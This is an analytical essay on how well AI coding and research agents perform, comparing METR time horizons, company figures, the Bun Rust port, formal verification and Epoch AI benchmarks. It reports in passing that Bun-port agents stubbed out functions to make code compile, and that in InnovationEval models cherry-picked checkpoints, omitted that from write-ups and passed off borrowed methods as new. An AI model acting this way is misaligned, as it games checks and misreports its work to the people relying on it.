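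The 12-minute figure for OpenAI looks reasonable, since the two published bands imply about 16 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure looks much too long. When METR tested public models on its new tasks in November, the longest horizon was 27 hours at 50% success, and the same model's 80% horizon must be shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, the best public model's 80% horizon would be about five hours, which is 25 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 33 times Google's.

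The smaller factors are about right, while the factors of 133 and 177 come mostly from an extrapolation that METR's later results don't support. The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's bands. That is still very large. A model with a 27-hour horizon and a curve as steep as GPT-5's should finish about 86% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's researchers got 46%.

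### Three objections

Naam addresses three objections in an addendum, one of which is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. The conversion from ECI to METR's scale is doubtful for the newest models, because it extrapolates from older, weaker ones. But the comparison with METR's direct measurements doesn't use ECI, and it still gives a factor of 12 at 50% success and about 25 at 80%.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead, which would make OpenAI and Google poor guides to the best AI systems. This could help explain the factors of 133 and 177, which compare the best model anywhere with work done at OpenAI and Google. It can't explain the factors of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with that company's own results.

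Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Newsroom America describes a METR study from earlier in November which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The published version was heavily redacted, and according to Naam, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence. Even the full study might not show how much work agents finish unaided, because a laboratory could move twice as fast with agents that need constant supervision.

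The strongest of the three is about impossible tasks. Researchers ask agents to fix bugs that turn out to be hardware faults, or to make unworkable ideas work. No engineer could complete these tasks, but an agent's failure at one can lower the success rate. METR designs its tasks to be possible.

A few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On the curve fitted to GPT-5's results, that would cut its 80% horizon from 25 minutes to about 11. Its 50% horizon would fall proportionally less, from 137 minutes to 104. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

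Impossible tasks could also explain why OpenAI's implied 80% horizon hardly changed while its 50% horizon more than doubled. As agents improve, impossible tasks account for a growing share of their failures. Naam points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict, and concludes that the gap is widening. He may be right about the 80% horizon, but impossible tasks affect it most, so the 50% horizon is better evidence of how fast the agents are improving.

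### Why agents do worse on company work

Impossible tasks are unlikely to account for a factor of 12 at 50% success, because nearly half the tasks would have to be impossible to make that much difference. METR's own experiments provide other parts of the explanation.

The first is whose hours define the length of a task. METR times newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its own test. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) says OpenAI's bands are based on how long its tasks take researchers, whereas EconoTimes refers only to a person. If the estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI could take 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale. Much of the gap would then come from measuring task length differently.

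Missing context also makes the work harder for the agent. It has only what the researcher typed and what it can find, so it may lack information the researcher has, such as which experiment failed last month or which of two similar files is out of date.

Results also depend on the standard used to judge the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about six times shorter when judged by maintainers than when judged by tests. OpenAI's classifier may be more lenient than a maintainer, but it uses signs of how the work turned out in practice, and researchers can reject a result that would have passed a test.

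Multiplying a factor of six by one of 5 to 18 gives roughly 30 to 110, a range that includes Naam's 33 and 41. This is only a rough illustration, since the two factors come from small studies of older models and partly overlap (a maintainer may reject a change because the agent lacked context). Still, it shows that a gap of this size could exist even if METR's measurements are correct.

Instructions may be just as important. Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to re-implement a program that would have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks. An agent that copies an existing program can run the original to check what the new one should do. A request such as "find out why this run is slow" has no such reference, and the researcher may not know what a good answer looks like until they see one. The agent also has to decide when to ask for help, since guessing can waste the whole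 session but a task finished with help no longer counts as unaided.

For a company deciding what to delegate, OpenAI's figures are the better guide to ordinary employee requests, which leave most of the background unwritten. Benchmark figures are closer to what the company could expect if someone first wrote down the context, stated what counts as finished and supplied a test. On a three-hour task, that preparation might take more time than it saves. It makes more sense for work that comes up every week, because the company has to prepare it only once.

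### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) compares agents with human professionals, a comparison missing from OpenAI's data. It uses real projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judge whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025, the best agent reached that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort, reached it on 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in the same comparison.

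Very little of this work is software engineering. Most of the projects are in fields such as video, graphic design, audio, architecture and computer-aided design, and game development is the main category that involves much programming. A high score could come almost entirely from better drawings and videos, so the index can't show how agents compare with software engineers, let alone the best ones. It is more useful as evidence that agents are improving quickly at paid work whose quality a person has to judge, a kind of work that METR's time horizons mostly leave out.

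The projects are also easier to hand over than most company work. A client who hires a stranger has to write a brief that the stranger can follow, so the brief includes much of the kind of context that OpenAI's researchers keep in their heads.

Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, which is below professional level but much closer to it than a comparison with 100% would suggest. If a second freelancer of equal skill did every project and the evaluators never called a tie, the second freelancer's work would be judged better than the first's half the time. Ties count in the agent's favour, so the score that represents equality is somewhat above 50%.

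## Whole programs and projects without a finished specification

In May 2026, one engineer supervising Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. The old program and its tests defined what the new one had to do. Agents do much worse when they have to find the method themselves. In an October test where they had to invent a way of training language models, the best result reached only 15% of the improvement that human researchers had published.

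### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Its developers wrote it mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers must release unneeded memory themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) traces many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks to mistakes in releasing memory. Rust is a language that can release memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

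Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The translation used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 and went through five stages.

1. Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the results into a guide. Agents then examined every field of every data structure to decide when the program could release its memory.
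2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. Agents translated all 1,448 files, at a peak of about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the new program worked yet.
4. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. Agents fixed failing tests until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not its author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to another library, but Rust would have freed the block immediately, before the library had finished using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

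When agents went wrong, Sumner changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing a folder ran commands that could hide or discard each other's unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. Sumner then had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

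Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 still failed. Sumner reports that nobody deleted or skipped a test. This method would have been much riskier for a project with few tests.

### Faults after the merge

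Sumner merged the new version on 14 May. By 8 July, the team had fixed all 19 known faults introduced by the translation. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a check that something is true always runs the code inside it. The Rust check that Claude chose runs that code only in developers' test builds. One such check also added a file to a list, so the released program stopped adding the file, which sometimes broke a feature that refreshes web pages during development.

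In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the old program had used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Two agents had reviewed every line, but the placeholder remained.

The new version had nineteen known faults, which is few for a change of about a million lines, and it fixed 128 older bugs. Claude Code switched to it in June. Willison found 563 Rust file names inside an installed copy of Claude Code, which is good independent evidence that the translated program was in everyday use.

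### GitHub's rebuild and the missing human baseline

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, replacing TypeScript with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests. GitHub successfully replaced the program piece by piece and kept releasing updates throughout. Sumner had replaced everything at once, also successfully, to avoid the temporary code that a gradual rewrite needs to connect the old and new parts.

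People reviewed GitHub's changes, but one person could hardly have read them all closely. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading 800,000 lines would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, questions the hype around headlines that credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer drove most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two. GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. Sumner similarly estimates that the work on Bun would have taken three engineers who knew its code about a year. Claude's work on it cost about $165,000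 at Anthropic's public prices.

Neither estimate is a good human baseline, because no team did either job by hand and both estimates come from people whose employers sell coding agents. "A whole team" for a year or two could mean five engineer-years or 20. Sumner's estimate for Bun may be too low, since each of the three engineers would have had to translate about 700 lines every working day, which is fast even for a mechanical translation.

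The saving on Bun would be large even if the estimate of three engineer-years were much too high. At the earlier rate of $150 an hour, three engineer-years cost about $900,000. If the job needed only one engineer-year, it would still cost about $300,000 and take far longer than 11 days. But this compares engineers working without AI with an engineer directing 64 agents, so it doesn't show what the agents would have produced without Sumner.

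### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, with another program checking every step of the proof. It has traditionally taken experts years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that finds crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs.

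OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project automatically converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make a test program crash with a memory error, such as writing outside the space it had reserved. A proof covers all of those inputs, whereas OSS-Fuzz can try only a tiny share of them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that OSS-Fuzz had missed and prepared fixes.

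The proofs run to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4, but they mostly establish much less. The seL4 proof shows that the system does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's show only that a library can't crash, which doesn't rule out wrong answers. Claude's proofs also don't cover parts of a library that its test programs never use. Claude did prove one result closer to seL4's, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

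It would therefore be wrong to credit Claude with 2,460 person-years of work (123 times 20). But very few projects could afford expert verification before, so most of these libraries would probably have had no proof.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells help with this, but their argument seems right. Anthropic's project avoided much of this difficulty because people had already written the tests that supplied the statements to be proved.

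### Rebuilding programs without their source code

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, gives more controlled evidence because nobody helps the agent during the task. The agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code or using the internet. The new version must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests.

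In the 14-hour run described earlier, which was one of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, for $251. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours, which is between 6 and 49 times as long as Claude took. Nobody timed an engineer on the task, so the human estimate is as weakly supported as those for Bun and GitHub.

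The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored highest at launch, at 56%, but that every model failed the most complex tasks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, June 2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take a person weeks to months. An agent worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days, at a cost of $2,600.

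Gotree is about 3% of the size of Bun, so agents working alone have succeeded on much smaller programs than an engineer can handle with agents. However, Bun's agents had an advantage, because they could read the original code.

Models have probably seen some of these open-source programs in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation, and agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Memorisation may still have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the successes. MirrorCode also measures only a program's output, so a high score doesn't mean a maintainer would accept the code.

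### Inventing a training method

Many projects have no existing program to copy. Three engineers at OpenAI, later seven, used Codex to build an internal product of about a million lines of code in five months. That is very fast, but here too engineers were directing the agents.

InnovationEval, another Epoch AI test, gives agents a goal but no method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) bases the test on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the paper that introduced SDPO, had to devise a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight AI chips for about 16 days, but no internet access.

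Fable 5 didn't improve on the existing technique. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Sol's technique also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and excluded gains made outside the task's rules, its share of SDPO's gain fell to 15%.

Both models' write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left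 them out. Both also presented borrowed methods as new. An employer using these agents for research would need someone to check every result, which would reduce the time saved.

Newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training, but they still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not acknowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 also failed to match the original when it had the paper's text. The agents struggled to make a known idea work, so a lack of ideas can't be the only problem.

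InnovationEval sets a demanding standard because researchers tend to publish the methods that worked. The test doesn't measure how often a human team would match SDPO with the same budget, and one invention is a very small sample. Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have scored far lower.

But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target in a November test with 25 machine-learning research problems. Agents had 12 hours and needed to develop their own experiments and measures of success. Kinniment and colleagues also found that people were better at tasks that depend on judgement. Agents did much better in FrontierCS 2, where they knew which part of a working system to replace and how its performance would be scored.

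### Upkeep over months

There is little evidence on how easily people can fix and extend AI-written programs over months or years. Sumner's account of Bun ends less than two months after the merge. The translation also kept the old program's structure, so that anyone who knew the Zig code could follow the Rust code. The translation therefore can't show how maintainable agent-designed programs are.

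Microsoft began experimenting with GitHub's Copilot coding agent on its .NET runtime, which has millions of lines of code, after the agent's release in May 2025. According to a summary on daily.dev, the agent opened 878 pull requests in ten months, and the project merged 535 of them. The bottleneck shifted from writing code to reviewing it. The agent succeeded at 84.7% of cleanup and removal tasks but only 54.5% of performance tasks, and it struggled with architectural judgement.

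These figures show that an agent can contribute steadily to a large project, but a merged change can still cause trouble later. The .NET team also found that tests the agent writes may treat incorrect behaviour as correct. Such a test would fail when someone fixed the fault.

A better study would follow similar AI-written and human-written programs for a year or more, counting faults and the time needed to add features. It would also have to account for cheap repairs by agents. Bun's team now continuously tests its parsers, the parts that read code and data files, with generated inputs. The testing system sends each fault it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix for a person to review. This had produced about 15 pull requests by July. If agents can keep repairing a program cheaply, employers may tolerate code that would be expensive for people to maintain, as long as the repairs don't make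 the code steadily harder to understand.

### What engineers still do

In January 2026, Hume listed debugging, design, verification and simplifying Claude's code as the work left to Anthropic's performance engineers. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the Bun port involved all four kinds of work.

Some problems came from outside the code. Work on Bun sometimes froze for minutes because Sumner had forgotten to raise the disk speed on the rented computer, so one slow search could hold up all the agents. Diagnosing such problems depends on knowing how the whole system fits together, including parts an agent may not think to inspect.

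Sumner also made the main design decisions, such as replacing the whole program at once and keeping its old structure. Claude did much of the planning that followed. For example, agents worked out where to move code so that about 100 parts of the program wouldn't have circular dependencies.

To verify the result, Sumner read much of the new code alongside the old and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and that the tests were running. Verifying code this way is a different skill from writing a correct function, and it becomes more important as agents write more code than people can read.

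Work to simplify the code continued after the merge. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety, and the team expects to reduce that share gradually. Agents can do much of the rewriting, but someone has to decide which parts are worth changing.

Engineers also prepare projects so that agents can work on them. In the .NET runtime, proper setup instructions raised the agent's success rate from 41.7% to about 71%, according to daily.dev, though newer models may have contributed. For a company with a large codebase, having an experienced engineer write down how to build and test it is still probably a better first step than giving agents more tasks.
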